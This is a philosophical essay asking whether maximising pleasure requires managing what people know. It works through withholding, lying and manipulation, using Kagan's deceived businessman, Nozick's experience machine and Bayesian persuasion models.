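# Does maximising pleasure require controlling what people know?

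## What hedonism values and how a person's knowledge can be controlled

A woman is enjoying a chess problem because she does not know the answer. If someone tells her, she will lose both the search and the moment of finding it. A reader's comment on *Joy in Discovery*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes how people do this to themselves when they get frustrated with a problem and cheat, after which they can no longer have the joy of solving it. The woman's friend already knows the solution to the chess problem but says nothing, because the friend cares only about how much pleasure the woman gets.

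Few people would object to that silence. But the friend kept quiet because they expected silence to bring more pleasure than speaking, and that reason applies just as well outside chess, to a bad diagnosis or an unfaithful husband. If pleasure is the only good, must anyone who tries to produce as much of it as possible manage what other people know, and sometimes deceive them?

### Hedonism about value

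Hedonism about value is the view that only pleasure is good in itself, apart from anything it leads to, and only pain or displeasure is bad in itself. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, traces the doctrine to the Indian philosopher Cārvāka, around 600 BCE, and to the Greek Aristippus. For a hedonist, knowledge is good only for its effects, just as medicine is good because it brings health. Knowing the solution to a chess problem, or the truth about one's marriage, is valuable only for the pleasure it brings and the pain it prevents. Heathwood reports one argument for hedonism that starts from the truism that what you don't know can't hurt you. If a state of affairs can benefit or harm a person only by affecting her experience, a fact that never affects her experience does neither.

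Hedonists use "pleasure" broadly. The list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* includes ecstasy, relief, tranquillity and Schadenfreude, and Heathwood includes solving a problem and finding something out. Not everyone would call the chess player's experience pleasure. Besser (2023), in *The Interesting and the Pleasant*, argues that interesting experiences have a value distinct from pleasantness. If she is right, a friend who counts only pleasure misses some of the value of a good puzzle. The example still works as long as the woman is also enjoying herself.

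The name "hedonism" is often used for both hedonism about value and psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure or displeasure motivates us. Jeremy Bentham asserted both in the first two sentences of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, but one can hold either without the other. In 1729 Bishop Joseph Butler pointed to desires for esteem, for being loved and for knowledge, all of which aim at something other than pleasure. According to Heathwood, almost nobody now argues from psychological hedonism to hedonism about value, hedonists included. The distinction matters for the chess player, who may want the answer for its own sake, even if she enjoys herself less as a result. A hedonist about value can accept that she wants it and still hold that getting the answer does her no good beyond the pleasure involved. If psychological hedonism were true, she would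 want the answer only so far as she expected to like having it, and much of the conflict between what people want to know and what they would enjoy would vanish.

Hedonism about value also differs from the moral rule that one should bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over pain one can. A theory of value ranks outcomes but leaves open what anyone should do about the ranking. Someone might think that a lie would produce the better outcome but that she must not tell it because she has promised not to. The instruction to maximise the good, meanwhile, implies nothing about pleasure without a theory of what is good. A person who thought knowledge good in itself could follow it by telling people everything. A hedonic maximiser combines hedonism about value with the rule. It is a person, institution or machine that always picks the option with the greatest expected balance of pleasure over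 pain.

"Expected" means weighted by probability. In the chessboard example, suppose the woman gets 2 units of pleasure, mostly relief, if her friend tells her the answer now (the numbers here are invented). If the friend stays quiet, she gets 10 if she solves the problem and −3 if she gives up in frustration. With a probability *p* that she solves it, her expected pleasure from silence is 10*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 13*p* − 3. That exceeds 2 whenever *p* is above 5/13, about 38 per cent. A hedonic maximiser therefore keeps quiet while she is doing well and speaks up once she is clearly stuck. The calculation gives no weight to knowledge or ignorance in itself.

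### What pleasure is

Philosophers disagree about what pleasure is, and their answers affect how closely it depends on belief. On felt-quality theories, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels, while on attitude-based theories it is a pleasure because the person likes it, wants it or is pleased about it. Bramble, in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, defends the felt-quality view and sets out the standard objections to both sides. Fred Feldman, the best-known recent defender of an attitude theory, compares sunbathing on a quiet beach with drinking a cold beer on a hot day and finds almost nothing that the two feelings share. Bramble answers that people are poor observers of their own experience, and that all pleasures might share a feeling spread too thinly for anyone to pick out. He also argues that attitude theories get the explanation backwards, since we like an experience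 because it is pleasant. *The Nature of Pleasure* (2007) proposes a compromise in which the attitude itself has a feel.

Feldman's central notion is attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased that something is so, as distinct from having a pleasant sensation. The example in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *What Is This Thing Called Happiness?* is Tom, who is pleased to be living in Massachusetts. Feldman even explains sensory pleasure this way. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Pleasure and the Good Life* puts his position, sensations become pleasures only because someone takes attitudinal pleasure in having them. And what pleases a person need not be real. Al Gore, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, might for a while have enjoyed his victory in the 2000 presidential election, which he had not won. (Whether such a pleasure is worth as much as one in a real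 victory is a separate matter, on which Feldman has a proposal of his own.)

If pleasure is a feeling, a belief is only one of its many possible causes, and a drug or a hot bath might work as well. But if the pleasure consists in being pleased that one has won, the person has to believe she has won, and anyone who wants to give her that pleasure has to make sure she believes it. Not all attitude theories have this consequence. On Heathwood's version, which Bramble considers the most plausible, a pleasure is an experience that its subject wants, for its own sake, to be having at that moment, and such a desire requires no belief about the outside world.

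Both camps can accept that some pleasures are belief-dependent, meaning that a person has them only because she believes something or does not know something. The chess player's pleasure depends on not knowing something. As an example of pleasures that depend on belief, Bramble mentions the quiet ones that come with barely conscious beliefs, such as the belief that one's loved ones are in good health.

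### Ways of controlling what someone knows

The friend at the chessboard used about the gentlest method there is. Others go further, roughly in this order:

1. **Open withholding** is keeping a fact from someone who knows that you are doing so. Puzzle setters do it, and so do conjurors. Mason (2024), in *Why we love to be baffled*, writes about leading corporate team-building sessions based on magic tricks, and thinks that people who refuse to hear how a trick works are asking to be three years old again.
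2. **Choosing when truths are told.** Parents wait until their daughter has sat her last exam before they tell her that the cat has died.
3. **Hidden withholding** is keeping a fact from someone who does not know that you are keeping anything from her. James Edwin Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has the example of hiding a section of the newspaper so that someone will not read about a distant earthquake.
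4. **Misleading truths.** John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for a fortnight, which is true, and leaves out that she went on a date with him last night.
5. **Lying**, on the traditional definition, is making a statement you believe to be false so that the other person will believe it. Teresa asks whether her new dress suits her, and her husband, who thinks it ugly and too tight, says yes.
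6. **Staging events.** A householder packs a bag as if for a holiday, in order to catch a thief. Far beyond this lies Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would supply a person with whatever experiences she liked.
7. **Erasing memories.** The everyday version is to distract a forgetful person at the right moment, so that something she has just learned is gone for good.

The order is only rough. An insincere compliment about a dress is surely less serious than secretly withholding something from a spouse for ten years. Some cases also don't belong to a single entry, because a delay can be open or hidden. It would be open, for example, if the daughter had asked her parents to save any bad news until after her exams.

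Some cases also fall between open and hidden. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen draws a similar distinction for governments, calling a secret shallow when the public understands that officials are withholding particular information, and deep when a small group of officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something. Pozen treats the difference as one of degree, which depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. Secrets in private life vary in the same way. A man who notices his family whispering in the week before his birthday knows that they are keeping something from him, but he may not know whether it is a party or an illness.

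### Which of these are deception, and which manipulation

Deception means intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief, whether by lying, by telling misleading truths or by staging events. The attempt has to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but not deception. Openly withholding the solution from the chess player is not deception either, because she knows that she is missing it.

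Philosophers disagree about whether secretly withholding information from someone, or erasing her memories, counts as deceiving her. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that making someone lose a true belief, or preventing her from gaining one, is a negative form of deception, and that a person can also deceive by omission, as when a parent doesn't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. On their view, hiding a newspaper from someone to keep her from learning the news is deception. The reply, which Mahon sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that being ignorant is different from being mistaken. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is, for example, doesn't falsely believe that it is Riga. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases its clients' memories of old relationships, and on this reply it makes them ignorant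 without deceiving them.

In a passage reproduced in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, the philosopher Joseph Ellin takes a middle position, counting deliberate withholding as deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion. The definition given above has the same effect. It makes hidden withholding a borderline case, because silence often sustains a false belief. A patient who has never wondered about her scan is merely ignorant of the result. But if she believes her doctor has told her everything, and the doctor is relying on her to keep believing it, the silence sustains her error, and that seems enough to count as deception.

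Some philosophers would narrow the definition of deception in another way, by requiring that the false belief rest on evidence the deceiver has arranged. Under that definition, an operation on Ben's brain that made him believe in English vampires would not deceive him. That may be the correct use of the word "deceive", but it would be strange if it made the operation more acceptable than a lie.

Manipulation means influencing someone towards an end without her full awareness or understanding. It includes deception, but also secretly withholding information for the sake of her pleasure, even if this leaves her with no false belief. Secretly timing bad news and erasing a memory she never agreed to lose are manipulation too. Withholding information openly usually is not, as long as she understands the purpose. If the friend openly withholds the chess solution so that the woman will stay at the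 board and miss a telephone call, the friend manipulates her, because she knows the solution is being withheld but not why.

This is one of several definitions of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, groups the main accounts by whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. A definition based on the target's lack of awareness belongs to the first group. The usual objection to it is that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips seem manipulative even though the target can see what is going on. The objection is fair, but it matters little for control over knowledge, because nagging does not work by keeping the target ignorant. On the trickery account, the manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or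 attention to the wrong thing. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails.

A harder case for any definition is a surgeon who says that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation, knowing that more people will agree to it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. Both statements are true, and neither has to cause a false belief. Defenders of such framing point out that the surgeon has to choose one wording or the other. Noggle responds with the example of a man on a packed underground train who uses the jostling to push a rival for a job out of the door. The man is not excused just because some bumping was inevitable.

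Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that definitions of manipulation vary along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and that no consensus exists. Harm is the decisive axis for a hedonic maximiser. If manipulation had to be harmful, a helper who left someone with more pleasure overall could not, by a hedonist's accounting, have manipulated her, whatever the helper had hidden. A definition that doesn't require harm leaves open whether the helper manipulated her.

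### Three senses of "require"

The claim that maximising pleasure requires deception, or control over what people know, is ambiguous. It could state a contingent fact about people, a law of their nature or a necessary truth, and different evidence bears on each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction for psychological hedonism.

In its strongest form, the claim is that maximising pleasure requires controlling knowledge in every possible world, so one coherent exception would refute it. If some creatures' only pleasure were warmth, for example, none of their pleasure would depend on belief, and a hedonic maximiser would have no reason to deceive them.

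A more modest reading takes human psychology and the available means as given. The answer then depends on how much of people's pleasure relies on what they believe, how often they discover the truth, how discovering it affects them, and whether something other than a belief could give them as much pleasure. These are empirical questions, so a new drug or a better way of detecting lies could change the answer.

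The claim might also hold only at the exact maximum. Suppose a policy of complete honesty would yield 1,000,000 units of pleasure over a lifetime, and the same policy with one lie would yield 1,000,001. A hedonic maximiser would by definition tell the lie, but someone who wanted people to have nearly as much pleasure as possible could be honest all her life. The answer may therefore depend on which sense of the claim is meant. One can consistently answer no about every possible world, answer yes about the exact maximum, and remain unsure about human beings as they are.

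## The case that maximising pleasure requires deception

The argument that a hedonic maximiser must deceive people takes human psychology roughly as it is. It has five premises:

1. Only pleasure is good in itself, and only pain or displeasure is bad in itself.
2. Some of people's pleasure depends on what they believe or do not know.
3. It is possible to set those beliefs, or preserve that ignorance, independently of the facts.
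4. No source of pleasure that works without beliefs yields as much for the same means.
5. The later costs of a false belief are smaller than the pleasure it adds.

So a hedonic maximiser gives people whatever beliefs please them most, and those beliefs are true only when the truth pleases them most.

Premise 1 is hedonism about value, which implies that truth has no value in itself. Heathwood supports it by imagining a person who has knowledge, friendship and the other things that non-hedonists prize, but who enjoys none of them and is utterly unimpressed by them. It seems odd to insist that these things make her better off.

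Premises 3 to 5 determine when lying maximises pleasure. If beliefs always followed the facts, a maximiser could make a wife believe her husband was faithful only by keeping him faithful. A maximiser with limited time and money would not cover up the husband's affair if a drug or a hot bath gave her more pleasure for the same effort. But lying often takes little time or money, so the maximiser could do both. Premise 5 would fail if hidden affairs usually came out and caused misery.

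Let *V*(*b*) be the pleasure a person gets from holding belief *b*, and *C*(*b*, *s*) the expected later loss of pleasure from holding it when the facts are *s*. A hedonic maximiser picks the *b* for which *V*(*b*) − *C*(*b*, *s*) is largest, so the facts affect the choice only through *C*. Suppose the wife gets 10 units of pleasure from believing that her husband is faithful, 2 from having no idea either way, and −20 from believing that he is having an affair. If false beliefs led to no later loss, she would get the most pleasure from believing him faithful whether or not he was, so even a true belief in his faithfulness would not depend on the facts.

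Suppose the false belief later reduces pleasure by *c*, while ignorance and knowledge have no such effect. Deceiving her then produces more pleasure than telling her the truth if *c* is below 30, but more than leaving her ignorant only if *c* is below 8. Between 8 and 30, leaving her ignorant produces the most pleasure. The argument therefore supports deception only if the false belief produces more pleasure than both ignorance and the truth.

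A maximiser will deceive someone at least once if premises 2 to 5 all hold in even one case it meets. Evidence that most lies backfire would make it lie less often without making it honest.

### Four versions of a puzzle

The friend at the chessboard could raise the woman's pleasure in at least four ways, only some of which require her to end up with a false belief.

The mildest method is to withhold the solution openly, which requires only that the solver not know it. Plenty of people seek this out. At the Mystery Hunt, a contest that the blogger ezyang (2012) describes, a puzzle may be a crossword, an album of bird pictures or a recording of seemingly random electronic pitches. The answer is always a phrase, such as "BOOTS", but the puzzle comes with no instructions for finding it. Contestants can phone the puzzle writers with a final answer, but they can't call to ask whether they are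 on the right track. They choose to take part knowing that the writers are withholding both the answer and the method.

Knowing that something is being withheld can even help. Gwern, in *on really trying*, quotes a story by the computer scientist Manuel Blum about Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who got stuck on a jigsaw puzzle as a child. His brother said he could tell him something, but didn't say what. Shannon learned only that there was something to notice, and that was enough for him to finish the puzzle.

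A second possibility is to let the woman solve the problem and then erase her memory of it, so that she can enjoy solving it again. *Joy in Discovery* opens with the mathematician Lagrange's remark that Newton was the most fortunate of geniuses because there is only one system of the world to find. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, jokes that Newton used up a substantial share of all the fun there will ever be in physics. Similarly, once the woman has solved a problem, she can't enjoy discovering the solution again unless she forgets it. If each solution gave her 10 units of pleasure and erasing her memory had no downside, a maximiser with no better problem to offer would have her solve the same one every evening for years.

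Here too ignorance of the solution is enough. The woman will probably also believe that she has never seen the position before, which is false, but most of her pleasure doesn't rest on that. People who have forgotten who the murderer was can enjoy a detective novel a second time, knowing perfectly well that they have read it. If she had asked for the treatment, the friend could leave a note by the board with the number of times she had solved it. (A note that read "412" might dampen her spirits, admittedly.)

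This changes if part of her pleasure comes from being first. *Joy in Discovery* retells a story about one of the physicists who worked out why stars burn, perhaps Fritz Houtermans or Hans Bethe. When his girlfriend remarked how beautiful the stars were, he replied that he was the only man in the world who knew why they shone. One reader concluded that this probably never happened. Yudkowsky accepts that being first is a tremendous high, but he is bothered by its "exclusivity clause" and asks why a discovery should be worth less because someone else already knows the answer.

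He considers several explanations for the joy of being first to discover something, and they have different implications for a hedonic maximiser. The most charitable is that nobody struggles for months with something she can look up, so only first discoverers get both the long struggle and the moment when everything falls into place. Keeping people from looking up the answer would then be enough, without making them believe anything false. A less charitable explanation is that people value things more when they have worked hard for them, which also requires no false belief. The least charitable is that the joy is about status and scarcity. In that case the discoverer has to believe that nobody got there before her, so without false beliefs, only one person per civilisation can have this pleasure for any given truth. A maximiser that hid every earlier solution could let a thousand people each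 believe they were first.

Yudkowsky's answer is to stop worrying about what other people know. He argues that in a large enough universe somebody has already solved every solvable problem, so if the joy of solving one required being truly first, nobody could have it. He concludes that a problem is a mystery to you as long as you don't know the answer, whoever else does. A solver who managed to feel this way would get everything she wanted from a puzzle whose answer was openly withheld, and her friend would have no reason to lie about who solved it first.

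Several readers doubted that people can manage it. One was not sure that anyone can choose their motives, another pointed out that the neighbour who knows the answer can tell you, while the alien can't, and a third wrote that without the prospect of status he probably wouldn't get much science done. Yudkowsky concedes that the joy of telling one's civilisation something new can be had only once. A few comments under an essay are weak evidence about people in general, but they make it likely that some solvers' pleasure depends partly on a belief that can be true of only one person.

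In the last version, the woman never solves the problem. The friend might tell her that her wrong answer is right, so her pleasure would rest on a falsehood. Or a pill might give her the pleasure of solving it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, recalls a talk by the futurist Greg Stock, who argued that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't voluntarily take them. Stock answered that they would be so much more fun that real scientific work couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said that he would therefore make sure never to take them.

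"Simulating the joy of discovery" could mean producing only the glow, much as some drugs reportedly give people a sense of insight, and the woman might then enjoy it knowing exactly what she had swallowed. It could also mean producing attitudinal pleasure in a discovery, which would require her to believe that she had made one. For this reason, one of the essay's readers doubted that the pill would work. He thought the taker's "mental tongue" would probe for the accomplishment and find nothing, and he compared this to phantom limb pain, which he understood to arise when the brain detects an inconsistency. The comparison is only a guess, but it suggests that a determined pill-maker would next try adding a false memory of the accomplishment. The pill would then deceive the woman just as much as the friend who tells her that her wrong answer is right.

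### Marriage, work and faith

The same argument applies to beliefs that matter much more to most people than chess problems do. The standard example is the philosopher Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman. Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, sets out the version in Kagan's *Normative Ethics* (1998). Two successful businessmen die believing that they had everything they wanted: a loving wife, adoring children, a thriving company and the respect of the community. One of them was right. The other man's wife was having an affair, his children and neighbours were using him, and his business partner had stolen so much from the company that it would soon be bankrupt. By stipulation, the two lives felt exactly the same.

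Nagel (1970), in *Death*, gives an earlier example similar to the businessman. He imagines a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, while others who despise him treat him politely to his face. Nagel is arguing against the truism that what you don't know can't hurt you, which implies that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they learn of it. Nagel thinks instead that the discovery makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad.

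A hedonist has to accept the truism that what you don't know can't hurt you. If betrayal harms its victim only through discovery, then preventing the discovery protects the victim as much as preventing the betrayal does, and it may well be easier. A well-hidden affair could even produce more pleasure than fidelity, because the husband and his lover enjoy it.

Some of the discomfort here may come from confusing two judgements. In *Me and My Life*, Kagan (1994) argues that how well off a person is differs from how well his life goes, and that the two may call for different standards. On that view, one could say the deceived businessman was as well off as he felt, although his life went badly. But the distinction makes no difference to a hedonic maximiser, because it counts only the pleasure in each life, which is the same.

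The businessman is a weak example of why anyone would set out to deceive. Deceiving him adds no pleasure, so a maximiser would have no reason to arrange such a life in place of the honest one. But once his wife and partner had betrayed him, it would have a reason not to tell him. Weijers also doubts that the two lives could feel the same, because the businessman would be unlikely to miss so much deceit and his wife's hugs would be less tender.

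Weijers's own replacement case is about Jenny and Fred, a happily married atheist couple. Jenny especially enjoys swapping arguments against religion with Fred. Then Fred, browsing religious websites out of curiosity, becomes a believer. He doesn't expect Jenny to love him less for it, but he fears that telling her would end her favourite pastime. An earlier disagreement about climate change had made them less keen to talk for a while. So he says nothing and goes on arguing as an atheist. Because his new faith celebrates marriage, he puts more effort into theirs, and Jenny is happier than she would have been if he had never converted. Weijers offers the case as a fairer test of what people think about deception, because they must weigh extra happiness against the truth. To a hedonic maximiser, Fred clearly did the right thing, and confessing would have been wrong.

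Weijers has to arrange many details to make this work. Fred watches online services only when he knows where Jenny is and which friends might drop in. He deletes his browsing history, owns no religious books and tells nobody. He and Jenny die together in a hot-air balloon accident, so she can never find anything revealing among his belongings. Each of these details removes a way the lie could have reduced her pleasure, and premise 5 holds in this marriage because of them.

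A comforting faith needs fewer precautions. Bovens observes in *Secular Hopes in the Face of Death* that the faithful typically take comfort from the hope of a life that transcends death. A maximiser would have reason to sustain belief in an afterlife whenever it comforted people more than it frightened or constrained them, and wouldn't need to find out first whether there is one. If there isn't, nobody will be in a position to be disappointed, though the belief may do harm in other ways, such as by leading people to make sacrifices for it all their lives.

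Hope also requires less than belief. Someone can hope for eternal life while thinking it unlikely, as long as she doesn't think it impossible. To protect her hope, a maximiser would only have to keep her from becoming certain that it would not be fulfilled, whereas a confident belief needs active support if the evidence is against it.

One could object that many people would hate to be in the position of Jenny or the businessman, and that a theory based on how people feel should take their desire for the truth into account. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, shows why this objection fails against Preference-Hedonism, a version of hedonism that counts only preferences about features of our lives that we can detect by introspection. If I strongly want other people not to deceive me, it is better for me on this theory to believe that nobody is deceiving me, whether or not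 the belief is true. A maximiser of this kind therefore has a reason to maintain that belief in anyone who cares strongly about honesty. Parfit contrasts this with the Success Theory, which counts all our preferences about our own lives, so that being wrong about the deception makes things worse for me. But accepting the Success Theory means giving up premise 1, because pleasure is no longer the only good.

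### The experience machine

Fred has to manage just one of a person's beliefs, but Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a device that could manage all of them. Neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, coming out of the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to make each new selection. While she is in the tank, she doesn't know it and thinks her experiences are really happening.

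Most of the pleasures Nozick mentions depend on that last condition. He kept it when he returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), and explained why. On entering, the user forgets that she has done so, and therefore never spoils a pleasure by realising that a machine produced it. He also added a random device for people who want some uncertainty about which of their preselected experiences they will get, which could give a chess player her suspense. So the machine has to keep its user ignorant of some things, such as whether she will win, and mistaken about others, such as whether there is a board.

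If every pleasure were like the warmth of a bath, the forgetting would be unnecessary, because warmth feels just as good when you know where it comes from. But some pleasures depend on what a person believes, and Nozick illustrates this with an example that involves no machine. He thinks few parents would wish their children a life of great satisfactions that depended on deceptions they never detected, in which critics only pretended to admire their art and a seemingly faithful partner had secret affairs. He says a person in that position takes pleasure in things because he thinks they are so, and not merely in thinking it. A deceived wife, for example, is pleased that her husband is faithful rather than that she believes he is, so she could not keep the pleasure once she learned the truth.

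Nozick meant the machine as an argument against premise 1. He expected people to refuse it and conclude that something besides experience matters to them. Hedonists have replies to this, and someone who accepts premise 1 can also read the machine as an illustration of where the rest of the argument leads. Unlike a victim of ordinary deception, Nozick's user decides to go in, and so agrees to her own later ignorance. A hedonic maximiser would value that consent only for its effects on pleasure. If a reluctant person would enjoy herself more in the machine, the maximiser would have a reason to put her there while she slept.

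In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky writes that he would not enter a holodeck, the simulated environment of *Star Trek*, even with a pill to make him forget it afterwards. He also objects to an external "puppet master" who steers people's lives without their knowledge. Even if two futures contained exactly the same experiences, he would think humanity had done worse in the one where somebody unseen had arranged them, because he cares whether people got where they are by their own efforts.

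This is an objection to premise 1, and Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that hedonism leads to the pill. He holds that a discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and someone takes joy in it. He sees no value in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody sees them. He can therefore accept Heathwood's thought experiment and agree that a person who gets no enjoyment from her knowledge may well gain nothing from it. It doesn't follow that enjoyment without knowledge is worth as much as enjoyment with it, and a hedonist defending the pill needs a separate argument for that.

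### Whether the pleasure would survive disclosure

The cases suggest testing whether the woman would still have the pleasure if whoever was managing her knowledge told her exactly how and why they were doing it, revealing no more than the explanation required.

If a pleasure depends only on someone not knowing something, we can often explain why we are withholding the information without revealing it. A friend can tell someone working on a puzzle, "I know the solution and I'm keeping it from you because you'll enjoy finding it", without giving her the solution. But if the pleasure depends on a false belief, explaining the deception reveals that the belief is false. For example, nobody can tell a wife that they are maintaining her false belief that her husband is faithful without also telling her that he is unfaithful.

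| Case | What disclosure would reveal | What would happen to the pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| The friend openly withholds the solution | Nothing new | It survives |
| The friend erases her memory of solving it | She has solved it before | The search and the finding survive, perhaps with less excitement |
| She believes she is the first to solve it | Others got there earlier | The pleasure of solving survives and the pleasure of being first goes |
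| She believes that her wrong answer is right | She has not solved it | It goes, though she can return to the problem |
| She takes a pill that produces only a glow | It was the pill | Much of it could survive |
| Jenny enjoys Fred's atheism | Fred is a believer playing a part | She might still enjoy the arguments, but not the agreement |
| The businessman enjoys his success | His wife, family and partner are false to him | It goes, and misery follows |
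| She lives in the experience machine | None of it is happening | The scenery might survive, as in a film, but not the love or the achievements |

The table leaves out comforting faith because the result depends on the believer's other reasons for her faith. If a priest told her that he would promise her an afterlife whether or not there was one, she would learn that his promise is no evidence, but not that there is no afterlife. Her comfort could survive if she also believed on other grounds.

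The test doesn't perfectly separate ignorance from false belief. A surprise party requires only that the guest of honour not know about it, but telling her beforehand that her friends are hiding something nice would spoil much of the surprise. She will usually be glad afterwards that they hid it, so some pleasures that fail the test when disclosure comes first would pass it when disclosure comes later.

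Some people's pleasure would survive learning the truth, but for the wrong reason. Nagel describes an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to a contented infant, with a custodian to satisfy his remaining desires. If someone had caused the injury deliberately, they could explain the whole plan to him and he would stay content, because he couldn't understand it. To get a sensible answer, one would have to ask how he would have felt about the plan while he could still understand it. A puppet master who worked openly, with everyone content to be steered, would also pass the test of telling people the truth, but wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky, who wants people to reach the outcome by their own efforts.

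The test has no moral authority for a hedonic maximiser, which cares whether a pleasure *would* survive disclosure only if disclosure might happen. But the test does measure how much pleasure concealment adds. Call the woman's pleasure *H* if her friend hides how they are managing her knowledge, and *O* if the friend is open about it. Concealment then adds *H* − *O*, and a maximiser will conceal only if that exceeds the pleasure it expects to be lost through hiding things and perhaps getting caught. If solving the problem gives her 10 units and believing herself first gives her another 4, hiding the earlier solvers adds at most 4. For the businessman, the difference is nearly all the pleasure he had. For the young Shannon, it may even have been negative, because he finished his jigsaw only after his brother revealed that he was withholding something.

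## The reply that withholding and timing the truth is enough

The friend at the chessboard keeps the solution from the woman without lying. A hedonist who dislikes the conclusion of the argument for deception could hope that most belief-dependent pleasure can be secured this way. A maximiser would choose what to reveal and when, announce the arrangement in advance, and never need to say anything false.

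In *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015) ask whether a well-intentioned adviser should always tell the whole truth. The standard answer in economics, which they trace to Blackwell (1953), is yes, because better-informed people make better decisions. That answer assumes that beliefs matter only through the decisions they lead to. Lipnowski and Mathevet instead let beliefs comfort or distress the listener directly. Some expectant parents, for example, don't want to know their child's sex, even though knowing would be practical. The adviser in the model wants only what is best for the listener, as measured by utility, which can include anything the listener cares about. If we count only pleasure, the adviser is a hedonic maximiser with one person to look after.

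The adviser has to choose a disclosure policy, a rule fixed in advance for what to reveal in each possible state of the world. In the standard model, as described in Kamenica's *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (2019), the listener sees the policy before she receives any message. When the message arrives, she works out how likely she was to get it in each state and revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A listener who does this is an informed listener, while a credulous listener takes messages at face value.

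### Why a known policy cannot make people too hopeful

Lipnowski and Mathevet point out that a kind doctor accomplishes little by passing on good news and keeping quiet about bad news, since a patient who knows the policy will take silence as bad news. The parents who wait until after their daughter's last exam to tell her that the cat has died have the same problem. If they would have told her that the cat was well, she can infer bad news when they change the subject. To protect her without misleading her, they would have to refuse to discuss the cat even when it was well.

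An informed listener's posterior must on average equal her prior. Suppose 100 patients all know that 50 of them are healthy. The doctor says "you are healthy" to all 50 healthy patients and to 30 of the ill ones, and tells the other 20 the truth. Of the 80 patients who hear the good news, 50 are healthy, so an informed patient who hears it puts her chance of being healthy at 50/80, or 0.625. The other 20 put theirs at 0. The average is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5, the same as the prior.

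Changing who hears what doesn't help, because any policy just sorts the same 50 healthy patients into groups. If *m* stands for a message, the rule is

Σ P(*m*) × P(healthy | *m*) = P(healthy),

where the sum runs over all the messages the doctor might send. Kamenica calls a set of posteriors that satisfies this condition "Bayes plausible" and notes that there is no other restriction. For any spread of beliefs that averages out to the prior, some policy will produce it. The doctor can therefore make some patients very hopeful, but only by making others less so.

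The average here is calculated from the patient's own starting belief, which may differ from her doctor's. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) analyse this kind of disagreement in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Suppose the patient thinks she has a 0.5 chance of being healthy and the doctor thinks it is 0.3. The doctor should then expect information to move the patient's belief towards 0.3 on average, and more informative policies to move it further. So the doctor can preserve the patient's excessive hope by saying nothing, but can't expect any known policy of disclosure to raise it above 0.5 on average.

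### What the patient would enjoy most

Suppose now that the doctor and the patient agree that her chance of being healthy is 0.5, that she can do nothing about it either way, and that her pleasure is the square root of the chance she assigns to being healthy. If the doctor says nothing, her pleasure is √0.5, or about 0.71. With full disclosure, it is 1 if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill, an average of 0.5. The policy of reassuring 30 of the 50 ill patients gives an average of 0.8 × √0.625, or about 0.63. Silence is the best of these policies, and of all policies the patient knows about. Good news would raise her pleasure by 0.29, while bad news would lower it by 0.71, and the two are equally likely.

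Next, suppose the doctor tells every patient that she is healthy. A patient who believes it gets 1. But if she knows that the doctor says this to everyone, she learns nothing from it, so she still thinks her chance of being healthy is 0.5 and gets 0.71, as if the doctor had stayed silent. The lie brings extra pleasure only to a patient who doesn't know the policy or doesn't draw the right conclusion from it.

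The square root was an arbitrary choice, and the best honest policy depends on it. Here is the same patient with three different relations between her pleasure and *p*, the chance she assigns to being healthy:

| Pleasure | Silence | Full disclosure | Everyone hears "healthy", policy known | Everyone hears "healthy" and believes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*p* | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| *p* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
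| *p*² | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |

If her pleasure equals *p*, she gets the same average pleasure from every policy she knows about. If it equals *p*², uncertain hope gives her less pleasure, and the doctor should tell her everything. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove more generally that saying nothing is best when the graph of pleasure against belief is concave (it flattens as hope rises), and telling everything is best when it is convex (it steepens). They explain that learning something is a gamble on what you will end up believing, so a person's attitude to information is a kind of attitude to risk.

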